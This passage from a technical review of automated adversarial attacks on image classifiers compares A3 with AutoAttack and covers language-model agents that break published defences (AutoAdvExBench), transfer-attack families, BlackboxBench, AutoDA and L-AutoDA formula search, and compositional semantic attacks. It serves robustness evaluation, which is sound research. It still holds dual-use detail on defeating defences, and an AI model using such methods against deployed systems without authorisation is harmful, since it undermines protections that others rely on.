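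This cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 57. A good attack may do poorly on the first 100 images by chance and be dropped, but the evidence suggests that this rarely matters. When Yao and colleagues started with only 50 images, average robust accuracy on eight defences rose from 9.96% to 10.12%. Quadrupling the search space with useless attacks and losses raised it to 10.30%, and trying 96 candidates instead of 64 brought it back to 9.97%.

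### The test on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity budgets of about 4/255 or 8/255. They allowed each attack 0.5 to 3 seconds per image in the standard runs. To make the comparison fairer, they added BPDA to AutoAttack and, where appropriate, used AutoAttack's version for randomised defences. For defences with a detector, an adversarial example counted only if the detector accepted it. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for nine of the models, labelled by designer.

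| Defence | Main idea | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | Adversarial training | 62.80 | 62.79 |
| Wu | Adversarial training | 60.04 | 60.01 |
| Sehwag | Adversarial training | 57.14 | 57.16 |
| Guo | Input transformations | 22.30 | 12.14 |
| Xiao | k-winners-take-all | 19.82 | 11.11 |
| Stutz | Detector | 77.64 | 39.54 |
| Metzen | Detector | 6.17 | 3.04 |
| Wu with random rotation | Randomness | 49.53 | 41.99 |
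| Grathwohl with JPEG and reverse sigmoid | Obfuscated gradients | 15.27 | 5.24 |

Including runs with extra computing time, A3 found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten defences. In the standard runs alone, it did so on nine, with a largest gain of 38.1 points. Three of the nine were combinations of existing defences, such as Wu's network with a random rotation.

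On the five leading adversarially trained models, A3's results differed from AutoAttack's by less than 0.1 percentage points. The change from 62.80% to 62.79% on the Gowal model amounts to one image in 10,000, and three runs of A3 on that model gave 62.79%, 62.80% and 62.83%. Yao and colleagues attribute the small differences to the fact that these models improve how a network trains without adding a new mechanism that an adaptive attack could target, and to the fact that the attacks A3 found for them were all variations of APGD. The results are consistent with AutoAttack's figures being close to the true robust accuracy, but they are weak evidence that no stronger kind of attack exists, because the search found only variations of APGD.

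Tuning the settings of four older attacks lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average, compared with the best of the four at its default settings. The tuned versions of PGD typically took more and larger steps. Restricting the choice of loss made the search's score 3.0% worse. Removing layers was the main reason for the ten-point gain on the last defence in the table. That defence has a reverse sigmoid layer, which distorts the network's outputs to obscure the gradient.

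Cross-entropy appeared less often in the winning attacks than hinge or DLR. DLR did badly in the 576-attack experiment, but A3 reports only the strongest combinations it finds. The defences also differed between the two, and many of those in A3's test were designed to frustrate standard attacks.

The paper describes A3 as typically twice as fast as AutoAttack on the defences where the two were about equally strong, but this excludes the time A3 spends searching for an attack. On the Gowal model, A3's attacks took 226 minutes and AutoAttack took 818, but A3's search took another 761 minutes, bringing its total to 987. With the search included, A3 was slower on all 24 defences. It also runs a new search for each defence, so it can't spread the search time over several similar models.

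### The largest gains needed more computing

Xiao and colleagues also combined k-winners-take-all with adversarial training. AutoAttack left this model with a robust accuracy of 64.91%, and A3 lowered it only to 63.56% when each attack had one second per image. With a limit of 30 seconds, A3 found a single NES attack that lowered it to 17.70%. The search took 1,548 minutes and running the attack took another 2,280, which together is about 24 times the 157 minutes AutoAttack took.

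The short time limit probably prevented A3 from finding this attack. An attack that exceeds its limit gets the worst possible score, and NES timed out during a search on another model. The Xiao model belongs far below Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which scored 44.69% at the same budget, but an evaluator who accepted the one-second result would have ranked it far above.

Some easy checks can indicate when the search needs more time. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of obfuscated gradients. For example, black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, or accuracy may stay above zero even when the attacker can change the image without limit. These checks can give an evaluator reason to distrust the current result, but they don't identify the right attack.

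A larger ensemble worked better against the Stutz detector, where three attacks reduced robust accuracy to 39.54% and eight reduced it to 26.87%, 50.8 points lower than AutoAttack did. The eight attacks took 205 minutes to run, about twice as long as AutoAttack, after a 659-minute search. AutoAttack had no extra time against either defence, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from choosing better attacks and how much from more computing. Extra computing can help without any search, as when more random starts of Square Attack lowered the robust accuracy of the k-winners-take-all model in the first section.

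### Comparison with expert attacks

Yao and colleagues compared A3 with three expert attacks that its search space didn't contain. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | AutoAttack | A3 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 77.64 | 39.54 (three attacks), 26.87 (eight attacks) | 31.6 |
| Xiao, with adversarial training, at 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
| Hu | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |

Stutz and colleagues had designed an attack that seeks confident wrong answers, and combining it with black-box attacks gave the 31.6%. A3 found a hinge loss on probabilities that serves much the same purpose, and a version of Square Attack that complements it. With eight attacks, A3 did 4.7 points better than the expert result.

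The expert attack on the Xiao model was NES, so Yao and colleagues removed NES from the search space to see whether A3 could find a substitute. A3 selected Square Attack with three different losses, and its result was within about two points of the expert result.

On the Hu model, Tramèr and colleagues moved gradually between the original image and an adversarial one to find a point the detector would accept. A3 has no component for this. Its search selected PGD with the L1 loss, a fairly weak attack that succeeds here because it doesn't make the network overconfident. None of A3's attacks account for the detector, so the search can only find one that happens to get past it. The remaining 3.07% is small, but it could mislead an evaluator into thinking the defence has some robustness left.

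These three cases are the best evidence that A3 can do more than repeat known attacks. The rest of the test is less demanding, because experts had already broken several of the defences and their techniques had helped to define the search space. A defence with a new mechanism might need a component that A3 lacks. Yao and colleagues accept this limit. They describe finding truly new attacks as a creative process that cannot be fully automated, and see A3 as a way to spare experts the trial and error. Their results therefore only partly contradict Tramèr and colleagues' claim. A program can tune an attack to a defence if people have supplied the right components.

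### Language-model agents that attack defences

A language model can write code that no one has listed in advance, so it isn't confined to a fixed search space. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could break published image defences without human help. An agent here is a model that can read files, write and run programs, and use the results to decide what to do next.

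The team started with 612,495 research papers. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 that might describe a defence, and manual checks left 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours' work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team also added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contains known defences rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible.

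For each defence, the agent is given the paper, the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within a fixed perturbation limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST). A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on the unaltered images. This threshold can't exceed 50%, so no known attack breaks the Gowal model, which stays above 60% under all of them. The set includes a few adversarially trained models, so even an excellent attacker might not break every defence.

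General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a specialised agent that works through four tasks, each with its own check. The table shows how many of the 51 research defences the agent completed each task for, using five language models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
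| Run the defence in a standard form | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Attack it with one step (FGSM) | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Attack it with many steps (PGD) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 20 of the 40 failures came at the first task, before the agent had computed any gradients. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. A3 avoids this difficulty because someone has to give it a working network. The low scores therefore partly measure software engineering skill, and are weaker evidence of how well a model understands attacks.

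The agent also had trouble with understanding. In one case, it replaced a blocking step's gradient with the sum of the input pixels, a single number that gives no useful direction. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never worked out how to fix it. Giving the model an earlier paper describing how to break the defence didn't significantly improve its success rate. This suggests that memorised attacks contributed little to the scores, although some of the defences have published breaks.

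The exercises were much easier. The table combines the March 2025 results with those that Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025.

| Agent | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but better on research code. The exercises alone, with their tidy code, would therefore have been a poor guide to which model is more useful to an evaluator. But the two sets contain different defences, so messy code may not explain the whole gap. A better test would give the agents each defence in both tidy and messy code.

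The results are also more than a year old, and Opus 4 is well behind the models of late 2026, so 37% may not be the current limit. In *Claudini* (2026), more recent agents took on the related task of writing attacks on language models. Their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but the agents mostly recombined known components and tuned their settings, and new ideas were rare.

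## Generating attacks without the target model's gradients

A3 and the language-model agents work from the defence's code. Without the code, a tester's main options are transfer attacks, which rely on a substitute model, and attacks that query the target itself, which sometimes returns only labels.

### How to build a transfer attack

An attack's success rate on the substitute model is a poor predictor of its success rate on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. BIM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but fooled VGG-16, another classifier, on only 36.5%. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. BIM did worse than FGSM on VGG-16 because its extra steps fitted the changes too closely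 to ResNet-50.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, sort the remedies into five families.

| Family | What the attack does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient stabilisation | Combines the gradients of several steps | MI (momentum) |
| Input augmentation | Computes the gradient on a transformed image | DI (random resizing and padding) |
| Feature disruption | Pushes the network's intermediate values away from those of the original image | FIA (targets the most important values) |
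| Changes to the substitute model | Makes the substitute smoother by retraining it or altering its layers | RFA (adversarially trained substitute) |
| Generative models | Trains a second network to produce the change in one pass | CDA |

The first four families each alter one component of the same loop, so a tester can combine them. Momentum plus random resizing gives

gᵢ₊₁ = μgᵢ + ∇L(f(T(xᵢ)), y) / ‖∇L(f(T(xᵢ)), y)‖₁

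xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(gᵢ₊₁)).

Here f is the substitute model, T resizes the image by a random factor and pads it to a fixed size, and μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. Clipping returns the image to the allowed region. Suppose μ is 1, the stored gradient for two pixel values is (0.5, 0.5), and the new normalised gradient is (−0.3, 0.7). The sum is (0.2, 1.2), so the attack raises both values, although the new gradient alone would have lowered the first.

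The table shows success rates, in per cent, from Wang and colleagues' tests of what each part adds. The vision transformer's design differs most from ResNet-50's because it processes an image as a set of patches.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| BIM with momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 |

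Altering the substitute model can make its attacks transfer better even when it makes the substitute much less accurate. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, images made with PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a DenseNet-121 79.6% of the time. IAA, a method that tunes the substitute's layers for transfer, raised this to 99.5% but lowered the substitute's own accuracy on the test images from 100% to 34.9%.

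### Equal settings change the rankings

Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images. The first version of their study covered nine defences. The latest version covers 11, adding Google's commercial image-recognition service and PubDef, a network trained to resist transfer attacks.

They argue that earlier comparisons often couldn't show which attack was better. The first version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (2023), reports that about half of the studies compared a new attack combined with an old one against the old one alone. For example, TI's designers tested TI, which shifts the image, plus DI against TI but never tested TI against DI. Such a test can show that two attacks work well together, but it can't show that the new one should replace the old one.

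The number of image copies also differed. An input augmentation attack can average the gradient over several randomly transformed copies of an image, and more copies help every attack in this family. The designers of the newer attacks used several copies for their own attacks but only one for DI and TI. In one test, VT, which adds random noise, succeeded on 68.62% of images with 20 copies, while DI succeeded on 65.38% with one copy and 76.46% with 20.

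When all five attacks in the family used five copies, DI, the oldest, came first on all four undefended targets, and Admix, the newest, came last. Zhao and colleagues say that DI and TI consistently do best, but their main results support this only for DI, because VT beats TI on two of the four targets.

The ranking reverses again in the newer benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where Admix averages 56.6% and DI 49.6%. Every attack there runs for ten iterations, but some average several gradients in each iteration. This probably explains the reversal, because DEM, a relative of DI that averages over several resized copies, reaches 68.1%. Giving every attack the same number of iterations can also be unfair, because Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks peak within about ten iterations and can then get worse, while most other iterative attacks need about 50. They recommend plotting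 success against the number of iterations.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark of more than 100 attacks, newer attacks don't reliably improve on older ones either. Several recent gradient-based attacks perform worse than VT combined with momentum, which dates from 2021.

### Which defence looks stronger depends on the attack

The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Zhao and colleagues measured for one or two attacks from each family, with ResNet-50 as the starting substitute. NRP is a network designed to remove adversarial changes, and DiffPure adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise with an image-generating model. The first row, calculated from the reported accuracies, shows how often each target mislabels unaltered images.

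| Attack | DenseNet-121 | NRP | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 22.2 |
| PGD | 79.6 | 78.9 | 13.1 | 22.1 |
| PI (momentum with a look-ahead step) | 92.1 | 93.3 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| DI | 99.0 | 81.4 | 16.1 | 22.9 |
| FIA | 97.5 | 71.6 | 28.5 | 25.1 |
| RFA | 77.7 | 21.0 | 69.4 | 62.0 |
| CDA | 99.2 | 3.9 | 62.0 | 26.0 |

The first row is the most relevant to adversarial training. DI has a success rate of 22.9% there, but the network mislabels 22.2% of the images without any attack, so DI adds only 0.7 percentage points. RFA is the only attack in the table that greatly increases this network's errors, although it is among the weakest against the undefended DenseNet-121.

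Tests with PI would suggest that DiffPure is a much stronger defence than NRP, and tests with CDA would suggest the opposite. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how the two defences were trained. NRP learned to remove smooth patterns like those CDA produces, and DiffPure is better at removing fine-grained noise.

The explanation is plausible, but the numbers may depend on the implementation. Wang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same generative attack, under the name CDTP and also at 16/255. It succeeded on 70.8% of images against NRP and 32.5% against DiffPure, so DiffPure looks like the stronger defence here, the reverse of the earlier result. They also tested a newer attack, OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations and succeeded on about 90% of images against both defences. A single strong attack may therefore expose weaknesses that once seemed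 to require two families of attack.

### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implements these components as a software library. It has separate modules for preparing data and models, attacking, defending, measuring results and analysing them. The attack module builds every transfer attack from four blocks, which transform the input, calculate the gradient, choose the update direction and apply the step. Attacks that query the target use four different blocks, which choose a starting point, submit the image, propose a change, and accept or reject it. A tester can combine attacks by editing a configuration file.

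The library includes 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each testing one attack on one target in one setting. Of these, 13,332 were of transfer attacks, 988 were of query attacks that use the target's scores, and 630 were of query attacks that use only its predicted label.

The best label-only attack in the benchmark was CISA, and the best score-based attack was MCG. Both use a substitute model to guide their queries to the target, so combining the two approaches works better than using either alone. SIA, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, was the best untargeted transfer attack. Some images, generally those far from the decision boundary, were hard for every query attack, so adding more query attacks would help little on them.

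Zheng and colleagues tested recombination directly by pairing 15 transfer attacks. They ran 98 of the 105 possible pairs, since the other seven were incompatible. Most pairs were stronger than either attack alone, and those containing SIA averaged 75.1% success. The best pair combined SIA with a method that attacks several separately trained networks at once, and reached 78.5%. SIA gained less from methods that sample variations of one network, although those methods do better than the multi-network method when each is used alone.

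Zheng and colleagues suggest that SIA's heavily transformed images work better with fully trained networks than with sampled networks. But using several separately trained networks also provides more information about how classifiers behave, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the combination. The paper reports a success rate for each pair, which doesn't show whether the pair succeeds on images where both methods fail when used alone.

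### AutoDA: searching for the attack's central formula

*Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) describes AutoDA, a system that searches for new attack code built from basic arithmetic instead of combining components people have already invented. The attacks it produces use only the target model's predicted label and limit the l2 size of the change to the image.

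AutoDA keeps the outline of the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the target model already mislabels. At each step, the attack proposes a new image and accepts it only if the target mislabels it and it is closer to the original than the current image. AutoDA searches only for the formula that generates the proposal. The formula takes the original image x₀, the adversarial image closest to x₀ so far (x), random noise n and a step-size setting s, which the outline adjusts automatically.

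A program may use up to 20 operations of ten kinds. Four add, subtract, multiply or divide single numbers. The rest add or subtract two images, multiply or divide an image by a number, or compute a dot product or an l2 length. Programs have no loops or conditions. Every program starts with three quantities already calculated: the difference between x₀ and x, its length d, and the direction u from x towards x₀.

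Almost all random programs are useless, so AutoDA discards most of them before they reach a classifier. One filter rejects programs that don't use all their inputs. The other runs each program on ten test inputs and rejects it unless every proposal is closer to the original. Of about 125 billion programs, 45.475% failed the first filter and 54.497% failed the second. The remaining 0.028%, about 35 million programs, passed both.

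Fu and colleagues tested the surviving programs on their own small network, which distinguishes aeroplanes from cars. Each program first ran for 100 steps on one image, in batches of 150, and the best in each batch then ran for 10,000 steps on ten images. The search took 50 runs, each lasting about two hours on one graphics card, and used up to 25 billion queries. All of these queries went to the small network and none to the target model.

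The winning program, AutoDA 1st, needs only ten operations, compared with 20 for the Boundary Attack in the same language. With m standing for the scaled noise s · n, its code simplifies to

x′ = x + d[(‖m‖² + u · m)u − m].

Adding the terms (u · m)u and −m leaves only the part of the noise at right angles to u, which moves the image sideways at random. The term ‖m‖²u moves it towards the original. The Boundary Attack also combines a sideways step with a step towards the original, so the search largely found the same idea again in a more compact form.

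The formula also explains a problem Fu and colleagues had on ImageNet. The proposal is always closer to the original if ‖m‖² is between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and s at 0.01, ‖m‖² is about 0.31, and each accepted step cuts the distance by about 11%. At the same s, an image of 299 by 299 pixels raises ‖m‖² to about 27, which moves the proposals further from the original, so they had to reduce the initial s to 0.001.

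The AutoDA team compared its two best programs with three hand-designed attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network, using 1,000 images from each dataset. Below 5,000 queries, both programs clearly beat all three attacks. With more queries, AutoDA 1st still beat the Boundary and Evolutionary attacks but fell slightly behind Sign-OPT, which estimates gradients from labels. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 20,000 queries gave success rates of 57.4% for AutoDA 1st, 60.3% for Sign-OPT and 43.1% for the Boundary Attack. AutoDA 1st performed well for a program that the team found using a two-class toy network.

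### L-AutoDA: a language model writes the formula

In *L-AutoDA*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the same outline but had a language model, GPT-3.5, write the formula as ordinary program code. The model wrote an initial set of programs, then combined pairs of good ones and made small changes. The search ran for 20 generations of ten programs and scored each program by the average distance it reached on eight CIFAR-10 images after at most 8,000 queries.

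The language model produced a competitive attack from roughly 200 programs, while AutoDA tried 125 billion. Guo and colleagues didn't test its attack against AutoDA's, but they did compare it with the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which were both designed by hand, on 1,000 images. They counted an attack as successful if the l2 change to the image was below 0.5.

| Attack | Mean distance at 2,500 / 5,000 / 10,000 queries | Success at 2,500 / 5,000 / 10,000 queries |
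|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1.91 / 1.09 / 0.45 | 14.7% / 26.2% / 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 2.05 / 1.28 / 0.90 | 9.2% / 16.1% / 24.6% |
| L-AutoDA | 1.52 / 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.0% / 0.5% / 80.3% |

At 5,000 queries, L-AutoDA has by far the smallest mean distance but almost no successes, because its distances vary little between images and most are still just above the success limit of 0.5. The Boundary Attack's distances vary widely, so some are already well below the limit. A tester who allows 5,000 queries would therefore choose a different attack depending on whether they compare mean distances or numbers of successes.

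The win at 10,000 queries also warrants caution. The search optimised for about that number of queries, and the test used one undefended network. Guo and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as the state of the art, yet it did worse than the older Boundary Attack, so its settings may not have suited the test.

The final formula is simple. Leaving out two corrections of less than 2%, it is

x′ = x + s(x₀ − x) + s · n,

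which moves the image a little towards the original and adds noise. Unlike AutoDA's formula, it doesn't shrink the noise as the image gets closer, so it relies on the automatic adjustment of s.

Two related papers have since searched for things other than attack code. *Blind Spot Navigation* (2025) cites L-AutoDA as an inspiration, but it looks for kinds of image content that confuse vision-language models. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) targets image classifiers, but it evolves the attacked images. L-AutoDA used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so its results are weak evidence of what a current model could write.

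### Does program search produce more varied attacks?

A program search can in principle find attacks that no list of known components contains. So far, its results look much alike. AutoDA's second-best program seems different at first, with 13 operations and a different order, but its code simplifies to

x′ = x + d[(1 + 1/‖x‖)(‖m‖² + u · m)u − m].

This is the winning formula with one term multiplied by 1 + 1/‖x‖, which is about 1.04 for a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image. Counting the two programs as separate attacks would count almost the same attack twice. L-AutoDA's formula differs more, but it uses the same outline, and its prompt included nearly the same suggested arithmetic operations. Neither team reported whether its attack outperforms competing attacks on particular images.

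The evidence for variety is better for recombined transfer attacks. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to recognise which of 24 attacks, including PGD, had altered an image. It identified the right attack 60% of the time and the right family 76%, compared with about 4% for a random guess at the attack. Attacks that alter images in different ways could still succeed on the same images, but the results for NRP and DiffPure suggest that the families also succeed against different defences. For now, an evaluator who wants variety should take attacks from several families and use program search to find one efficient label-only attack.

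The similarity may come more from the searches' goal than from their method, since both looked for a single best attack. In their survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe quality-diversity methods, which keep the best candidate for each kind of behaviour. *RAISE* (2026), a paper on using language models to design algorithms, describes EoH-S, a system that looks for a set of complementary programs. An attack search could similarly credit each new program only for the images on which it finds a smaller change than every attack already in the pool.

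## Combining colour, geometry, weather and other image changes

Most of the attacks described so far change each pixel value separately and limit the changes with an lp norm. Many changes that leave an image's content clear exceed such limits. For example, brightening a photograph by a fifth of the pixel range moves pixel values by up to 51/255, more than six times the usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10. Attacks that use such changes limit the settings of the change instead, such as the angle of a rotation or the density of fog.

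### Turning a transformation into an attack

Write A(x; δ) for the altered image, where δ now holds the settings of a transformation. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(f(A(x; δ)), y) subject to α ≤ δ ≤ β.

If A is differentiable, the gradient passes back through the classifier and then through A, so PGD can adjust A's settings just as it adjusts pixels. For brightness, A(x; δ) = x + δ, with the same δ for every pixel value, so the attack can't raise one pixel and lower its neighbour as an l-infinity attack can. The gradient for δ is the sum of the gradients for all the pixel values, and gradients with opposite signs cancel out.

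In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues combined five such transformations, which they call semantic, with an ordinary l-infinity attack.

| Component | What the setting does | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Shifts every colour around the colour wheel | −π to π (the whole wheel) |
| Saturation | Multiplies the saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Adds to every pixel value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
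| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Turns the image | −10° to 10° |
| l-infinity | Changes each pixel value separately | 8/255 (CIFAR-10) or 4/255 (ImageNet) |

Each component starts from a random setting and takes ten steps in the direction that increases the loss. Each brightness step is 0.05, so the attack can cross the whole brightness range in eight steps.

Other transformations have far more settings. The flow field in Assion and colleagues' attack has two per pixel, and a fog attack can adjust the many values that a graphics algorithm uses to draw the fog. The transformation can also be a neural network. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) used networks that edit portraits, with settings for attributes such as eyeglasses, age and skin complexion. They searched for settings that changed a gender classifier's output,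 and found that attacks with more adjustable attributes were stronger.

### Why the order matters

Suppose an attack brightens a pixel of 0.5 by 0.2 and multiplies it by a contrast factor of 1.3. If brightness comes first, the result is

(0.5 + 0.2) × 1.3 = 0.91.

If contrast comes first, it is

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.85.

The difference of 0.06 is almost twice an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Different settings can't always make up for it, because each order can produce images that the other can't. With a contrast factor of 1.3, the brightness-first order can add up to 0.26 to a pixel value, but the contrast-first order can add only 0.2. With a factor of 0.7, the limits are 0.14 and 0.2 respectively.

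Five components can be applied in 120 orders, and six in 720. Hsiung and colleagues avoid trying them all by temporarily blending the components, much as DASH blends attacks. Every component gets a weight at each position in the sequence. With two components, the first position might be 70% brightness and 30% contrast, and the second the reverse. The blended image changes smoothly with the weights, so the attack can follow the gradient to weights that increase the loss. The attack then rescales the weights so that they add up to one for each position and each component, and converts them into a single order. It repeats this up to five times, stopping as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong.

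Applying the changes in a learned order makes the attack stronger. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks with Mądry and colleagues' method, the five semantic changes reduced robust accuracy to 31.5% in random orders and 21.3% in learned orders. In an ImageNet test, a contrast change followed by an l-infinity attack fooled a network trained with the same method on 58.2% of the images it had labelled correctly, compared with 48.8% in the opposite order. The opposite order is probably weaker because the l-infinity attack fits its pattern to the exact image it receives, and a later contrast change disturbs that pattern.

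### Norm-trained networks under combined changes

The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for three CIFAR-10 networks with the same design. Generalised adversarial training, Hsiung and colleagues' own defence, trains on all six components. The combined attacks apply their components in learned orders.

| Training | No attack | Hue | Brightness | l-infinity (PGD) | Five semantic changes | All six components |
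|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2 | 81.8 | 92.1 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| Mądry | 87.0 | 70.8 | 77.0 | 53.5 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Generalised | 82.1 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 46.6 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Under the five semantic changes, the Mądry network does much worse than the undefended one. The attack fools it on 75.5% of the images it first labels correctly, compared with 53.6% for the undefended network, so its lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the gap. The same reversal appears on ImageNet, where the Mądry network scores 9.0% and the undefended one scores 20.6%.

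Combining the five changes also fools the Mądry network on more images than trying each one separately could. Used alone, they fool it on 19.3% (hue), 2.6% (saturation), 9.3% (rotation), 11.7% (brightness) and 8.4% (contrast) of the images it first labels correctly. Together, these separate attacks could cover at most 51.3% of the images, so at least 24% fool the network only when the changes are combined. However, each change keeps its full range in the combination, with no limit on the total, so some of the gain comes from altering the image more overall, as with the double fog in the bird-and-bicycle contest.

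Networks trained against norm-bounded attacks may be especially vulnerable to colour changes. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tested nine models on images with rotated hues, and the adversarially trained one lost the most accuracy. The paper attributes this to adversarial training, which discourages a network from relying on fine texture and can leave it more dependent on colour.

*TaFD* (2026) argues that robustness to fine pixel changes conflicts with robustness to large semantic ones. Hsiung and colleagues' defence fits this claim. It does far better than the Mądry network under semantic changes, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 41.9%, compared with 49.2% for the Mądry network.

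Hsiung and colleagues also ranked the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. The rank correlation between AutoAttack and the combined attacks was only 0.36 with a random attack order and 0.38 with a learned one, which they see as evidence that lp tests are incomplete. But the two versions of the combined attack had a rank correlation of 0.16 with each other, so ten models may be too few to give stable rankings.

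### ImageNet-UA

Hsiung and colleagues tested their defence on the six components it was trained on, so their results don't show how well it would work against snow or fog. Defences tested on ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for "unforeseen" attacks, may not be trained on the benchmark's attacks. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA with six attacks. The paper's 2023 version, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has 19, eight of which form the core of the benchmark. All 19 use PGD to adjust the settings of a transformation, with an lp limit on the settings rather than the pixels.

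The table compares people's accuracy on attacked images with the best result among ten selected models. The human test used fewer classes and multiple-choice answers, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Core attack | Change to the image | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Adds rings like wood grain | 91.4% | 47.9% |
| Glitch | Greys the image and shifts colour channels in horizontal bands | 80.2% | 23.8% |
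| JPEG | Alters the compressed form of the image | 93.4% | 52.6% |
| Gabor | Adds patterned noise | 93.4% | 32.0% |
| Kaleidoscope | Adds coloured polygons | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Pixel | Averages colours within blocks | 92.6% | 17.2% |
| Elastic | Warps the image with a smooth flow field | 92.0% | 42.6% |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes of varying intensity | 90.0% | 30.2% |

Attacks need gradients to search this many settings effectively. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 forward passes per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient-based attacks left it at 7.2%.

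Setting the strengths is difficult because the attacks' limits have no common scale. For example, ε values of 0.25 for Elastic and 15 for Snow don't show which attack is stronger. To solve this, Kang and colleagues adversarially trained networks against each attack. They set the minimum strength at the largest value for which such a network stayed within about three points of normal accuracy. The maximum was the smallest value that either reduced such a network's accuracy below 25% or produced images that confused people. They then chose six strengths in between that were about as difficult for the trained networks as a reference set of l-infinity attacks.

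Their score for one attack is

100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack).

If the model's accuracies add up to 210 and the reference accuracies to 350, the score is 60. The score puts attacks on a common scale based on how hard each one is to learn to resist, which may differ from how much it disturbs a person.

Kaufmann and colleagues instead use three fixed strengths. Their UA2 score is the average accuracy over the eight core attacks at medium strength. Like any average, it can hide a severe weakness. For example, a ResNet-50 trained against l2 attacks has a UA2 of 13.9%, but its accuracy is 39.7% under JPEG and 0.3% under Kaleidoscope.

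### Does lp robustness predict the score?

The next table compares UA2 with accuracy under a PGD attack at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. DINOv2, ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin are large modern networks that had no adversarial training.

| Model | No attack | l-infinity | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| Vision transformer, l-infinity training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt, l-infinity training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
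| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Swin | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, l2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, normal training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Kaufmann and colleagues found that lp robustness and UA2 are correlated among adversarially trained models, but across all models, lp robustness is a poor predictor of UA2. For example, ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measurable l-infinity robustness, but its UA2 is almost twice that of the l-infinity-trained ResNet-50.

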